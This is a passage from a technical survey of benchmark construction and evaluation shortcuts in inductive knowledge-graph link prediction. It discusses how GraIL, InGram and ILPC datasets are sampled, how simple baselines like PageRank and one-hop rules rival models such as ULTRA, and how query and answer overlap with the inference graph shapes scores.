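For InGram, Lee and colleagues needed test-time graphs with new relation types, so they also split the relation types. Their procedure takes two extra inputs: p_rel, the share of relation types to reserve for test time, and p_tri, the share of test-time triples that should have a reserved relation type.

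1. Keep the largest connected part of the source graph.
2. Reserve a random share p_rel of the relation types.
3. Choose roots and add their neighbours within two hops, taking at most 50 neighbours per entity at each hop. Keep the triples between these entities that have an unreserved relation type. The largest connected part of the result is the training graph.
4. Delete the training graph's entities from the source graph.
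5. Choose new roots in the remainder and expand them in the same way. Select triples between the collected entities so that a share p_tri has reserved relation types and the others have relation types from the training graph. The largest connected part is the test-time graph.
6. Divide it 3:1:1 into known facts, validation triples and test triples.

In the Formula One example, p_rel = 0.4 reserves two of the five relation types. If these are "team principal" and "spouse", the training graph loses triple 4. With p_tri = 1, the test-time graph contains only triples 11 and 12. With p_tri = 0.5, it could also include triples 8 and 9.

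The procedure produced twelve datasets from three sources. Each dataset's name gives the approximate percentage of test-time triples with new relation types. The numbers in brackets are the number of relation types in the training graph and in the test-time graph.

| Triples with new relation types | From NELL-995 | From Wikidata68K | From FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | NL-100 (55; 53) | WK-100 (67; 37) | FB-100 (134; 77) |
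| 75% | NL-75 (96; 116) | WK-75 (52; 65) | FB-75 (134; 186) |
| 50% | NL-50 (106; 119) | WK-50 (72; 93) | FB-50 (153; 205) |
| 25% | NL-25 (106; 120) | WK-25 (47; 74) | FB-25 (163; 216) |

The percentage of relation types that are new can be quite different from the percentage of triples that contain them. For FB-75, Lee and colleagues reserved 40% of 237 relation types, or about 95, so at most about half of the 186 relation types in the test-time graph can be new. These new types account for 75% of the graph's triples.

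Rebuilding these datasets requires applying the cap to each entity that the search expands, as in step 3. Shomer and colleagues describe the cap as 50 entities per root at each hop, but ten roots would then give at most 10 × (1 + 50 + 50) = 1,010 entities, and the training graph of FB-100 has 4,659 entities from ten roots.

In the mixed datasets, old and new relation types can be compared within one graph. On NL-50, every model that Lee and colleagues tested had a higher MRR for triples with old relation types than for those with new ones. InGram scored 0.330 on old types and 0.244 on new ones, while GraIL scored 0.264 and 0.082. Old relation types also help models that learn rules about specific relation types. NBFNet outperformed InGram on FB-25 (0.224 to 0.133), and Lee and colleagues attribute such results to simple rules among the old relation types.

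### RMPI: new pairings of GraIL's graphs

Geng and colleagues had found a cheaper way to get new relation types for tests of their model, RMPI. The four GraIL versions of a source cover different numbers of relation types, so the training graph of one version can go with the test-time graph of another:

1. Take the training graph of version i.
2. Take the test-time graph of version j, which should have more relation types.
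3. Delete test-time triples that contain an entity from the training graph.
4. For a stricter test, also delete all test-time triples with old relation types.

NELL-995.v2.v3, for example, pairs the v2 training graph, which has 88 relation types, with the v3 test-time graph, which has 122, including 51 that do not occur in the training graph. Step 3 is necessary because the two graphs are separate samples of the same source and can overlap. It reduces the test-time graph from 9,668 triples and 122 relation types to 6,749 triples and 116 relation types, of which 49 are new. Step 4 leaves 4,174 triples, all with new relation types.

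The other three datasets are NELL-995.v1.v3, NELL-995.v4.v3 and FB15k-237.v1.v4. Other pairings had too few new relation types or too few test triples. In NELL-995.v1.v3, the most extreme case, 98 of the 106 relation types at test time are new, but only because the v1 training graph happens to contain just 14 of the relation types in NELL-995.

### ILPC 2022: a random division of the entities

Galkin, Berrendorf and Hoyt (2022), in *An Open Challenge for Inductive Link Prediction on Knowledge Graphs*, returned to the new-entity setting with two larger datasets for a public competition, ILPC 2022. Their source was CoDEx, a benchmark taken from Wikidata, and they did not use roots or neighbourhoods:

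1. Merge the training, validation and test triples of the source.
2. Draw a sample of the entities for the test-time graph. All the others go to the training graph.
3. Keep each triple whose two entities are on the same side.
4. Drop test-time triples with relation types that do not occur in the training graph.
5. Remove disconnected nodes so that each graph is in one piece.
6. Hold out about 10% of the test-time triples for validation, 10% for testing and 10% for a private test set, which the organizers kept for the final ranking.

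| Dataset | Relation types | Training entities | Training triples | Inference entities | Known facts at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILPC22-S | 48 | 10,230 | 78,616 | 6,653 | 20,960 |
| ILPC22-L | 65 | 46,626 | 202,446 | 29,246 | 77,044 |

The competition paper lists 96 and 130 relation types, exactly twice the numbers that Shomer and colleagues give, probably because it counts inverses.

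This method discards every triple whose two entities fall on different sides of the split. If a share p of the entities goes to the test-time graph, the expected share of discarded triples is 2p(1 − p). For ILPC22-S, p is 6,653 / 16,883 ≈ 0.39, so about 48% of the triples should be lost. Judging by its size, the source graph was the medium version of CoDEx, which has 206,205 triples. The finished dataset has 108,280, or 47% fewer.

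Unlike GraIL's datasets, ILPC 2022 has connected graphs, and its evaluation ranks the true answer among all entities in the inference graph instead of 50 random candidates. But Shomer and colleagues found that the two sampling methods tend to produce similar graphs and that simple baselines score well on both.

### What stays the same after the cut

All four procedures remove shared entities, and two also introduce new relation types, but both halves of each dataset still take their facts from the same source. In a dataset cut from FB15k-237, both halves use Freebase's schema, meaning its relation types and its conventions about what each can connect. The same editors and import programs decided which facts to record. Toutanova and Chen removed near-duplicate relation types before the cut, so this also affects both halves. In NELL-995, the halves share the errors of one extraction program.

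New relation types also come from this schema. InGram's procedure reserves them at random, so a relation type closely related to one in the training graph is as likely to be reserved as any other. For example, Freebase has many relation types about films, and a random split will usually put some in the training graph and reserve others.

The regularities among relation types therefore tend to survive. Ott and colleagues give the example that a film has the same genre as its prequel. A model can learn this rule from one set of films and apply it to another because the same relation types describe both. Teru and colleagues likewise say that GraIL's independence from entity identity relies on the schema staying the same.

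Teru and colleagues tested GraIL on the test-time graphs, which have new entities, and on held-out triples of the training graphs, using randomly sampled wrong candidates both times. The average Hits@10 over the twelve datasets works out at 0.774 with new entities and 0.769 with old ones, which suggests that new entities made little difference overall. Scores with new entities were higher on WN18RR (0.73 against 0.67) and lower on FB15k-237 (0.80 against 0.85). The averages don't support Teru and colleagues' conclusion that the task is harder with new entities, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of test triples come from graphs of different sizes.

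*Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* argues that in some of the twelve datasets, the training and test-time graphs differ substantially in structure. This is true of NELL-995 v1, where the average entity has 3.6 triples in the training graph and 9.2 in the test-time graph. But this difference arose by chance from the sampling, so doing well on the dataset shows that a model can handle a denser sample of the same facts. That is a weaker test than a graph about another subject with its own conventions.

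### What the benchmarks rule out

These datasets did solve the problem their builders designed them to solve. When all the entities are new, a model gets no help from stored entity vectors or from rules about particular entities, such as the rule that people born in Amsterdam are Dutch, another example from Ott and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues tested CompGCN, a graph neural network that normally learns a vector for each entity, by giving the new entities random vectors. On NL-0, an additional dataset with new entities but no new relation types, CompGCN's MRR was 0.005, compared with 0.263 for NBFNet and 0.269 for InGram. On the twelve datasets with new relation types, its MRR never exceeded 0.015.

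The result was different on GraIL's NELL-995 v1, where the inference graph has only 225 entities. CompGCN ranked the right answer first in only 0.5% of queries, but its Hits@10 was 0.750, even with all entities as candidates. Random vectors hold no information about the training graph, so the model presumably narrowed down the candidates using the links in the inference graph.

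## Simple baselines that score well on these benchmarks

Methods that learn no relational patterns can also do well on graphs much larger than NELL-995 v1. Three studies, two from 2024 and one from 2026, compared such methods with trained models on the datasets from the previous section.

### Personalized PageRank

Shomer and colleagues ranked candidates by Personalized PageRank (PPR), which measures how close the nodes of a graph are to a chosen starting node. Imagine a walker who starts at the query entity and keeps moving to a random neighbour, but at each step has a probability α of jumping back to the start. The PPR score of an entity is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run:

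pr_s = α Σ_{k≥0} (1 − α)^k W^k x_s

The vector x_s has a 1 for the starting entity s and zeros elsewhere, and W contains the probabilities of moving from one entity to another. W^k x_s gives the probability that the walker is at each entity after k steps without a jump. The factor (1 − α)^k gives longer walks less weight. With α = 0.15, it is 0.72 for two steps and 0.44 for five.

The baseline has three steps:

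1. Take the inference graph and discard the relation types and the direction of the triples.
2. Compute the PPR scores for walks that start at the query entity.
3. Rank all entities by their scores.

It has no trained weights and never uses the training graph.

In the Mercedes graph from the previous section, for example, the three known facts form a chain: George Russell, Lewis Hamilton, Mercedes, Toto Wolff. The query is (Mercedes, racing driver, ?), and the true answer is Russell.

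| Entity | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | PPR score (α = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Lewis Hamilton | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.28 |
| Toto Wolff | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.18 |
| George Russell | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.12 |

Hamilton is a known correct answer, so the filter removes him, and Russell ranks third, behind Mercedes itself and Wolff. Third is last place on this tiny graph, but if the graph had a thousand more entities far from Mercedes, Russell would probably still rank third, and the query would count as a success for Hits@10. PPR would give the same scores for (Mercedes, sponsor, ?).

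The table gives the average Hits@10 in each group of datasets for PPR and for the best supervised model that Shomer and colleagues found for each dataset.

| Datasets | PPR | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GraIL's WN18RR v1–v4 | 0.660 | 0.734 |
| GraIL's FB15k-237 v1–v4 | 0.427 | 0.662 |
| ILPC22-S | 0.198 | 0.251 |
| ILPC22-L | 0.225 | 0.146 |
| InGram's FB-25 to FB-100 | 0.214 | 0.296 |
| InGram's WK-25 to WK-100 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
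| WN18RR, full graph | 0.462 | 0.599 |
| FB15k-237, full graph | 0.027 | 0.666 |
| CoDEx-M, full graph | 0.090 | 0.490 |

PPR's average score is 80% of the best models' average on the ten datasets with new entities only, 76% on the eight with new relation types, but only 29% on seven full graphs in the transductive setting. Distance from the query entity seems to be the important factor, since ranking candidates only by how many triples they have works much less well. On WN18RR v1, that method has a Hits@10 of 0.104, compared with 0.771 for PPR.

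### How sampling separates true and wrong answers

Shomer and colleagues attribute these results to the length of the shortest path between the query entity and each candidate. For each dataset, they subtracted the average distance to true answers from the average distance to wrong ones. Across 25 datasets, this difference had a correlation of 0.87 with PPR's Hits@10.

Cutting a subgraph out of a larger graph sharply increases the distance to wrong answers but leaves the distance to true answers about the same. The gap between the two distances is 0.46 hops in FB15k-237 but averages 2.42 in the datasets that InGram's procedure makes from it. For WN18RR, the gap grows from 4.1 to 6.3 hops in GraIL's versions.

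This is because several short routes usually connect a true pair. When GraIL's procedure deletes a well-connected entity such as Monaco, two members of the same racing team are still two hops apart through the team, but two people who have only living in Monaco in common may end up much further apart. Shomer and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing pairs at the same distance. Among pairs three hops apart in FB15k-237 v4, the PPR score of true pairs was on average more than four times that of wrong pairs.

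The cleaning of FB15k-237 may also contribute to the contrast. Toutanova and Chen's filter for direct links ensures that the true answer is never a neighbour of the query entity on the full benchmark. PPR tends to rank neighbours first, so it does particularly badly there. The training triples of FB15k-237 never went through this filter, and a new split can turn them into test triples.

Changing the settings of the sampling procedure did not solve the problem. Shomer and colleagues varied the number of root entities and the cap on neighbours, and PPR's Hits@10 on the resulting datasets ranged from 0.166 to 0.408. The lowest value came with a training graph of only 7,599 triples, and PPR scored higher with larger training graphs.

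### Repair by graph partitioning

Their alternative cuts the source graph where it has few connections anyway:

1. Divide the source into parts with spectral clustering or the Louvain method. Both look for groups of entities with many links inside the group and few to the rest of the graph.
2. Select parts with properties similar to those of the source, including the distance gap.
3. Use one part as the training graph and the others as separate inference graphs.
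4. For the new-entity setting, delete triples with relation types that the training graph lacks.
5. Hold out 10% of each inference graph as test triples, and take the validation triples from the training graph.

Removing one part has little effect on distances within another, because few short paths pass through both. The training graph's entities are also no longer chosen first.

The new datasets come from WN18RR, CoDEx-M, FB15k-237 and HetioNet, a biomedical graph that was not a source for the earlier benchmarks. The table gives Hits@10 with all entities as candidates. RED-GNN is a graph neural network similar to NBFNet.

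| Setting and source | Inference graph | PPR | InGram | RED-GNN | NBFNet | ULTRA, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-entity, CoDEx-M | 1 | 0.112 | 0.201 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.466 |
| New-entity, WN18RR | 1 | 0.662 | 0.380 | 0.729 | 0.755 | 0.719 |
| New-entity, WN18RR | 2 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.294 | 0.388 |
| New-entity, HetioNet | 1 | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.683 | 0.728 | 0.691 |
| New-entity, HetioNet | 2 | 0.022 | 0.223 | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.863 |
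| Fully inductive, FB15k-237 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.238 | 0.216 | 0.275 | 0.696 |
| Fully inductive, FB15k-237 | 2 | 0.124 | 0.202 | 0.333 | 0.262 | 0.645 |
| Fully inductive, CoDEx-M | 1 | 0.109 | 0.204 | 0.292 | 0.477 | 0.457 |
| Fully inductive, CoDEx-M | 2 | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.265 | 0.176 | 0.911 |

Shomer and colleagues trained separate versions of ULTRA, each without the source of the dataset it was tested on. Otherwise, the test triples might have been in its training data.

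PPR's average is now about 35% of the best supervised models' average. On HetioNet, PPR is close to useless, while RED-GNN and NBFNet rank most answers in the top ten, so these models must use more than distance. WN18RR is an exception, as PPR still has a Hits@10 of 0.662 on its first inference graph, about the same as on GraIL's versions. The repair aims to make the new datasets resemble their source, and PPR already does well on the full WN18RR.

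Shomer and colleagues conclude that the new datasets are harder. This is clear for WN18RR, where NBFNet's average Hits@10 falls from 0.722 on the old versions to 0.525 on the new ones. For FB15k-237 they report an average drop of 9.5%, but this figure includes PPR itself. The five trained models fell by only 1.5% on average, and three of them improved.

### Ranking against 50 random wrong answers

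Another weakness of many published scores is the short list of candidates. GraIL has to extract and process a separate subgraph for every candidate triple, so Teru and colleagues ranked the true answer against only 50 random wrong ones. Most later papers on the same datasets copied this protocol.

Random guessing then has a Hits@10 of 10/51, or 19.6%, because the true answer is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks. Ott and colleagues count 50 candidates including the true answer, which gives 20%.

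A model that predicts only the type of entity the answer should be does far better than chance. Suppose a graph has 3,000 entities, 300 of which are people, and the answer to a query is a person. The model ranks all the people first, in random order. If every entity is a candidate, the answer is in the top ten 3.3% of the time (10/300). But if the answer is ranked against a random sample of 50 wrong answers, only about five of those are people, so it is in the top ten more than 99% of the time.

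Ott and colleagues built a baseline that works in this way:

1. In the training graph, collect all entities that occur as the head of a relation type b, and do the same for its tails.
2. For every other relation type h, compute the share of these entities that also occur as the head of h, and the share that occur as its tail. These shares are the confidences of simple rules, such as "an entity that has a teammate can be the tail of racing driver".
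3. For a query with relation type h, find the rules that apply to each candidate in the inference graph, and score the candidate by the highest confidence among them.

This calculation does not use the query entity. For (Mercedes, racing driver, ?), it gives a high score to every driver with a teammate, whatever team they drive for.

The next table gives the average Hits@10 on GraIL's four FB15k-237 datasets under both protocols. NodePiece is a graph neural network that, in this setting, describes an entity by the relation types of its triples. DRUM learns logical rules by training a neural network.

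| Model | About 50 random candidates | All entities |
|---|---|---|
| Type-only baseline | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| NodePiece | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| NBFNet | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| AnyBURL | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| DRUM | 0.55 | 0.42 |

With random candidates, the baseline ranked first of 14 methods on FB15k-237 and third on NELL-995. Its average on NELL-995 fell from 0.883 to 0.284 when it had to rank all entities. It ranked thirteenth on WN18RR because WordNet's word senses don't have clear types. MRR is less vulnerable to the problem than Hits@10 because it gives more weight to ranking the true answer first. By MRR, the baseline ranked seventh on FB15k-237 and thirteenth on the other two.

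Ranking against all entities also changes which models look best. On FB15k-237, NodePiece leads the rule miner AnyBURL by 0.173 with random candidates but trails it by 0.134 with all entities. Ott and colleagues suggest that NodePiece is better at learning types than at judging individual links. NBFNet stays near the top under both protocols.

They recommend ranking all entities wherever possible. This took ten hours with GraIL on FB15k-237 v3, so they also published lists of 50 wrong answers of a suitable type for each query. If the true answer is the band Oasis, for example, the wrong ones include Katy Perry and AC/DC. On these lists, NodePiece again scores below AnyBURL, by 0.068.

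### Mixed protocols in later work

Some authors now keep results from the two protocols separate. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (Pradel, 2026) excludes the model of Zhou and colleagues from a comparison because its published scores come from 50 sampled candidates.

*Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, a June 2026 paper that uses the partitioned datasets from CoDEx-M, WN18RR and HetioNet, mixes the protocols. It ranks the true answer against 50 random wrong ones for its own model, MGIL, but takes the scores of most other models from Shomer and colleagues, who ranked all entities. It reports a Hits@10 on CoDEx-M of 0.701 for MGIL and 0.436 for NBFNet. Random guessing would score 0.196 with 50 wrong answers and about 0.001 with all 8,003 entities in the inference graph.

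MGIL's design makes the comparison especially hard to interpret. It merges all entities with the same set of incoming and outgoing relation types into one node of a smaller graph, then initializes the entities with vectors learned on that graph. This in effect groups entities by type, and type information is what helps most in ranking against random candidates. On the second WN18RR graph, MGIL's Hits@10 is more than twice that of NBFNet (0.759 against 0.294), but its MRR is only slightly higher (0.203 against 0.176), even with the easier candidates. These results can't show whether MGIL is better than NBFNet.

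### Popular answers

Ranking all entities doesn't remove every shortcut. Two of Ott's co-authors were also involved in the third study, from the 2026 KR conference on knowledge representation. In it, Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues, in *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion*, show that cutting up a graph makes some answers unusually common. Their main example is the relation type "profession" in FB15k-237:

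| | Full graph | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | actor, 20.7% | singer-songwriter, 38.4% | musician, 35.0% | actor, 66.2% | film producer, 36.9% |
| Second most common | screenwriter, 7.9% | comedian, 35.9% | writer, 27.1% | film director, 18.1% | film director, 27.4% |
| MRR of ranking by popularity | 0.432 | 0.583 | 0.482 | 0.848 | 0.669 |

Popularity ranking gives every person the same list of professions, ordered by frequency. On v3 it has an MRR of 0.848 for these queries.

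This happens because the training and test-time graphs aren't allowed to share entities. "Actor" is an entity in Freebase, just like each person who is an actor, so it can be in only one of the two graphs. If it is in the training graph, the test-time graph can't include the fact that someone is an actor. The same thing happened with Monaco in the Formula One example. The few categories that remain in a test-time graph then account for most of the answers.

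### A baseline that looks only one hop away

Meilicke and colleagues turned this observation into a baseline with four kinds of rule. The examples come from the inference graph of FB15k-237 v3.

| Rule uses | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How common the answer is | A person's profession is actor | 66.2% |
| Whether the query entity has a certain relation type | Someone credited with a film is a film director | 33.3% |
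| One specific fact about the query entity | Someone with a certain visual-effects award is a makeup artist | 26.3% |
| A direct link between the query entity and the candidate | If Y is a friend of X, X is a friend of Y | 66.6% |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Fill in these patterns with all the entities and relation types of the inference graph.
2. Compute each rule's confidence, which is the share of its predictions that are already in the inference graph.
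3. For a query, find the rules whose conditions hold, and score each candidate by the highest confidence of any rule that predicts it.

None of the baseline's rules needs a path of two or more triples, and the baseline doesn't use the training graph. Meilicke and colleagues ran it with a restricted version of AnyBURL in less than six minutes per dataset on an office laptop.

They compared it with the published scores of ULTRA and of earlier models on 27 datasets. A supplement from the University of Mannheim adds results for the popularity rule alone. The table gives the average MRR for each group, with all entities as candidates.

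| Datasets | Popularity rule alone | Full baseline | ULTRA, zero-shot | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraIL's WN18RR (4) | 0.026 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.640 |
| GraIL's FB15k-237 (4) | 0.199 | 0.487 | 0.497 | 0.477 |
| GraIL's NELL-995 (4) | 0.295 | 0.637 | 0.576 | 0.464 |
| ILPC 2022 (2) | 0.177 | 0.286 | 0.296 | 0.100 |
| InGram's FB (4) | 0.270 | 0.362 | 0.395 | 0.166 |
| InGram's WK (4) | 0.166 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.152 |
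| InGram's NL (5) | 0.256 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.291 |
| All 27 | 0.202 | 0.429 | 0.435 | 0.342 |

The baseline beats zero-shot ULTRA on ten datasets, though several of the differences are tiny. On six, it also beats ULTRA fine-tuned on the dataset's own training graph. It beats the best earlier model on 23 datasets, all except the four from WN18RR.

Meilicke and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks don't provide enough evidence that models transfer relational knowledge from one graph to another. They think the simplest explanation is that ULTRA and the baseline both exploit the uneven frequencies in the inference graph. They suggest that the earlier models did worse partly because those models can't use these frequencies.

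They also question the strict separation of entities. In practice, a new product usually belongs to an existing category, and a new protein may interact with known ones. Tests such as Wikidata5M-SI avoid this problem by adding new entities to a known graph.

### How far the baseline explains ULTRA's scores

ULTRA's weights come entirely from other graphs, so it must still have learned something there that is useful on new ones. This could be a general way of picking up local statistics, which the baseline has built in, or it could include longer patterns such as "racing driver, then teammate". We can't tell which from the averages, because two methods can have the same average and succeed on different queries, and Meilicke and colleagues don't compare the methods query by query.

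Popular answers explain only part of the baseline's success. The popularity rule alone has less than half the MRR of the full baseline, and it contributes almost nothing on WordNet. Its MRR on WN18RR v4 is 0.007, although the supplement describes its contribution as "never insignificant". The baseline's success on WordNet must come from the other rules, probably largely from those that reverse a direct link, as the inverse rule of Dettmers and colleagues did on the full WN18RR.

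The partitioned datasets don't solve this problem. The supplement from the University of Mannheim gives the baseline's Hits@10 on seven of the nine inference graphs, all except the two from HetioNet:

| Setting and source | Inference graph | PPR | One-hop baseline | ULTRA, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-entity, CoDEx-M | 1 | 0.112 | 0.442 | 0.466 |
| New-entity, WN18RR | 1 | 0.662 | 0.666 | 0.719 |
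| New-entity, WN18RR | 2 | 0.240 | 0.430 | 0.388 |
| Fully inductive, FB15k-237 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.644 | 0.696 |
| Fully inductive, FB15k-237 | 2 | 0.124 | 0.596 | 0.645 |
| Fully inductive, CoDEx-M | 1 | 0.109 | 0.443 | 0.457 |
| Fully inductive, CoDEx-M | 2 | 0.154 | 0.875 | 0.911 |

ULTRA beats the one-hop baseline on six of the seven, but never by more than about 0.05. Shomer and colleagues took ULTRA's large lead over NBFNet and InGram in the fully inductive setting as a sign that it generalizes much better to new relation types. The one-hop baseline has most of the same lead over them without any training. On the first FB15k-237 graph, for example, the baseline scores 0.644 and NBFNet scores 0.275.

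The comparison also depends on which ULTRA scores one uses. Pradel reran the released version of ULTRA and mostly got lower results than the published ones that Meilicke and colleagues used. On NELL-995 v1, for example, the MRR was 0.727 instead of 0.785. The published figures come from an older implementation, and according to its documentation, the released version scores slightly lower on datasets where only the entities are new. On GraIL's twelve datasets, ULTRA's average falls from 0.549 to 0.522, while the one-hop baseline scores 0.561. On InGram's thirteen, ULTRA still leads the baseline, 0.345 to 0.329.

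Pradel's own experiment shows that such scores require little training. It represents every fact and every relation type as a node, so that an ordinary graph neural network can process any knowledge graph. A standard graph attention network, trained for 30 minutes on the 4,245 training triples of FB15k-237 v1, has an average MRR of 0.434 on the 25 GraIL and InGram datasets. The rerun of ULTRA averages 0.430 and the one-hop baseline 0.440. TRIX has the highest published average in Pradel's comparison, 0.462, about 0.02 above the one-hop baseline.

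## How much of a test triple the inference graph already shows

Because an average MRR doesn't show which queries a model gets right, Gregucci and colleagues grouped test queries by how much the inference graph already contains about each one, and scored ULTRA, MOTIF and TRIX separately on each group. The inference graph never contains the test triple, but it often contains triples that share two of its three parts.

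### Query half and answer half

A query (h, r, ?) with the true answer t comes from the test triple (h, r, t). This triple has two halves, or half-links:

- The query half is (h, r). It counts as seen if the inference graph contains (h, r, e) for some entity e other than t. The query then already has a known answer.
- The answer half is (r, t). It counts as seen if the inference graph contains (e, r, t) for some entity e other than h. The entity t is then a known answer to the same question about something else.

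Gregucci and colleagues illustrate the four possible cases with a graph about France. In simplified form, its known facts are (France, comprises, Paris), (Champ de Mars, comprises, Eiffel Tower) and (Paris, has landmark, Eiffel Tower). The Champ de Mars is the park in front of the tower.

| Case | Query | True answer | Triple that shows the query half | Triple that shows the answer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
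| Both seen | (France, comprises, ?) | Eiffel Tower | (France, comprises, Paris) | (Champ de Mars, comprises, Eiffel Tower) |
| Answer only | (Paris, comprises, ?) | Eiffel Tower | – | (Champ de Mars, comprises, Eiffel Tower) |
| Query only | (France, comprises, ?) | Champ de Mars | (France, comprises, Paris) | – |
| Neither | (Paris, comprises, ?) | Champ de Mars | – | – |

The two halves swap roles when the model predicts the head. The true answer to (?, comprises, Champ de Mars) is France, which is already the head of a "comprises" triple, so this is an answer-only query. The tail query from the same triple, (France, comprises, ?), is query-only. In the Formula One example, (Mercedes, racing driver, ?) is also query-only, because the graph already contains one answer, Lewis Hamilton, but does not yet list George Russell as anyone's racing driver.

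There can still be evidence in the "neither" case. For example, a model can use the path that connects Paris to the Champ de Mars through the Eiffel Tower.

### The audit of 57 benchmarks

Gregucci and colleagues counted the four cases in the 57 graphs that Galkin and colleagues used for ULTRA, three for pretraining and 54 for zero-shot tests. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) still uses the same 54 graphs to compare a new model with ULTRA and TRIX. The table groups the benchmarks by the setting they were designed for and gives each benchmark equal weight.

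| Benchmarks | Both seen | Answer only | Query only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transductive (16) | 54.3% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 5.9% |
| New-entity (18) | 32.5% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully inductive (23) | 38.1% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 5.9% |
| All (57) | 40.9% | 26.5% | 25.5% | 7.1% |

The answer-only and query-only shares are equal in every benchmark that scores both head and tail queries. They differ in the transductive group because three of its benchmarks have only tail queries.

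According to Gregucci and colleagues, this mix is an unintended by-product of how the builders split their graphs. The proportions vary widely. Both halves are seen in 98% of the test triples in Hetionet, a biomedical graph, but in none of the test triples in NELL-995.

Three thinned versions of FB15k-237 show how much depends on the density of the inference graph. They keep 10%, 20% and 50% of the original training triples, while their test sets stay nearly the same:

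| Training triples kept | Both seen | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.7% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 41.1% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 57.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 68.0% | 1.6% |

In *Are We Wasting Time?*, Cornell, Karlgren and colleagues (2024) counted almost the same thing, but to find out which candidates an evaluation can skip. In FB15k-237, 83.8% of the test answers had already occurred in the same position of the same relation type, as had 90.7% in YAGO3-10. The both-seen and answer-only shares from the 2026 audit add up to 83.2% for FB15k-237 and 90.6% for YAGO3-10. The 2024 paper's figure was only 52.0% for ogbl-wikikg2, a Wikidata benchmark with 2.5 million entities that is not in ULTRA's suite.

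### Scores in the four cases

For the zero-shot scores, Gregucci and colleagues left out the three pretraining graphs and three others in which at least one case has no queries. These are the average MRRs on the remaining 51:

| Case | ULTRA | MOTIF | TRIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen | 0.392 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| Answer only | 0.547 | 0.529 | 0.561 |
| Query only | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.184 |
| Neither | 0.245 | 0.267 | 0.268 |
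| All queries | 0.358 | 0.359 | 0.378 |

Queries with only the answer half seen are the easiest, even easier than those with both halves seen, and queries with only the query half seen are the hardest. The order of the cases is the same for all three models and in all three groups of benchmarks. For each model, the gap in MRR between the easiest and hardest cases is about as large as the model's overall MRR.

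NELL-995 v1, one of the excluded graphs, is an extreme example. Each of its test triples has exactly one seen half. ULTRA has an MRR of 1.000 on the answer-only queries and 0.513 on the query-only ones, which gives the overall MRR of 0.756.

The averages for "neither" are less reliable than the others because some graphs have very few such queries but still get equal weight. One fully inductive graph, about science, has only about 22. MOTIF beats ULTRA by 0.239 on those queries, which accounts for roughly three quarters of MOTIF's average lead in the fully inductive group. MOTIF's lead on the new-entity benchmarks is more reliable, since it beats ULTRA on 16 of 17.

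### Same model, different mix

The MRR on a benchmark is the weighted average of the MRRs in the four cases:

MRR = Σ_c p_c · MRR_c

where p_c is the share of queries in case c. Two benchmarks can therefore give a model different scores even if it does equally well on both in every case. Suppose a model's MRR in each case always equals ULTRA's average from the table above. The example applies these scores to the actual mixes of FB15k-237 and WN18RR:

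| Case | MRR | Share in FB15k-237 | Contribution | Share in WN18RR | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen | 0.392 | 68.0% | 0.267 | 22.1% | 0.087 |
| Answer only | 0.547 | 15.2% | 0.083 | 32.8% | 0.179 |
| Query only | 0.133 | 15.2% | 0.020 | 32.8% | 0.044 |
| Neither | 0.245 | 1.6% | 0.004 | 12.3% | 0.030 |
| Total | | | 0.374 | | 0.340 |

The mix alone makes a difference of 0.034, more than the 0.020 that separates ULTRA from TRIX on the 51 graphs. The choice of direction can matter even more. The version of FB15k-237 with 10% of the training triples has only tail queries, of which 41.8% are answer-only and 19.3% query-only. With the same scores in each case, the model's MRR would be 0.393. If the benchmark had only head queries instead, these two shares would swap, and the MRR would be 0.300.

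Real benchmarks also differ within each case. ULTRA's actual MRR is 0.354 on FB15k-237 and 0.457 on WN18RR. This is the opposite order from the example, mainly because ULTRA scores 0.824 on WN18RR when both halves are seen. Both graphs were in its pretraining data, so neither score is zero-shot. Reporting the cases separately removes the effect of the mix, but one benchmark's queries can still be harder than another's.

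### Why a seen answer half helps

ULTRA marks the queried relation type before it passes messages through the graph. For (Paris, comprises, ?), messages from Paris reach the Champ de Mars and continue along its "comprises" triple to the Eiffel Tower. The Eiffel Tower's final vector therefore contains evidence that it can be the tail of "comprises". An entity that is never the tail of "comprises" in the graph lacks this evidence. If it is the true answer, the model has to rank it above many candidates that have the evidence.

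To find out how much of this is learned, Gregucci and colleagues built a version of ULTRA whose relation and entity networks keep their random initial weights. They used ULTRA's usual three training graphs to train only the final network, which has about a tenth of the weights and turns an entity's vector into a score. Their paper gives the random version's answer-only and query-only averages. The other averages for that version in this table come from the per-graph results.

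| Version of ULTRA | All queries | Both seen | Answer only | Query only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random encoders | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.419 | 0.129 | 0.258 |
| Pretrained | 0.358 | 0.392 | 0.547 | 0.133 | 0.245 |

The version with random encoder weights already has most of the advantage on answer-only queries. Even random weights transform messages along "comprises" differently from other messages, and the final network, which is still trained, can learn to recognize the result. The control shows that the advantage doesn't depend on learned encoders.

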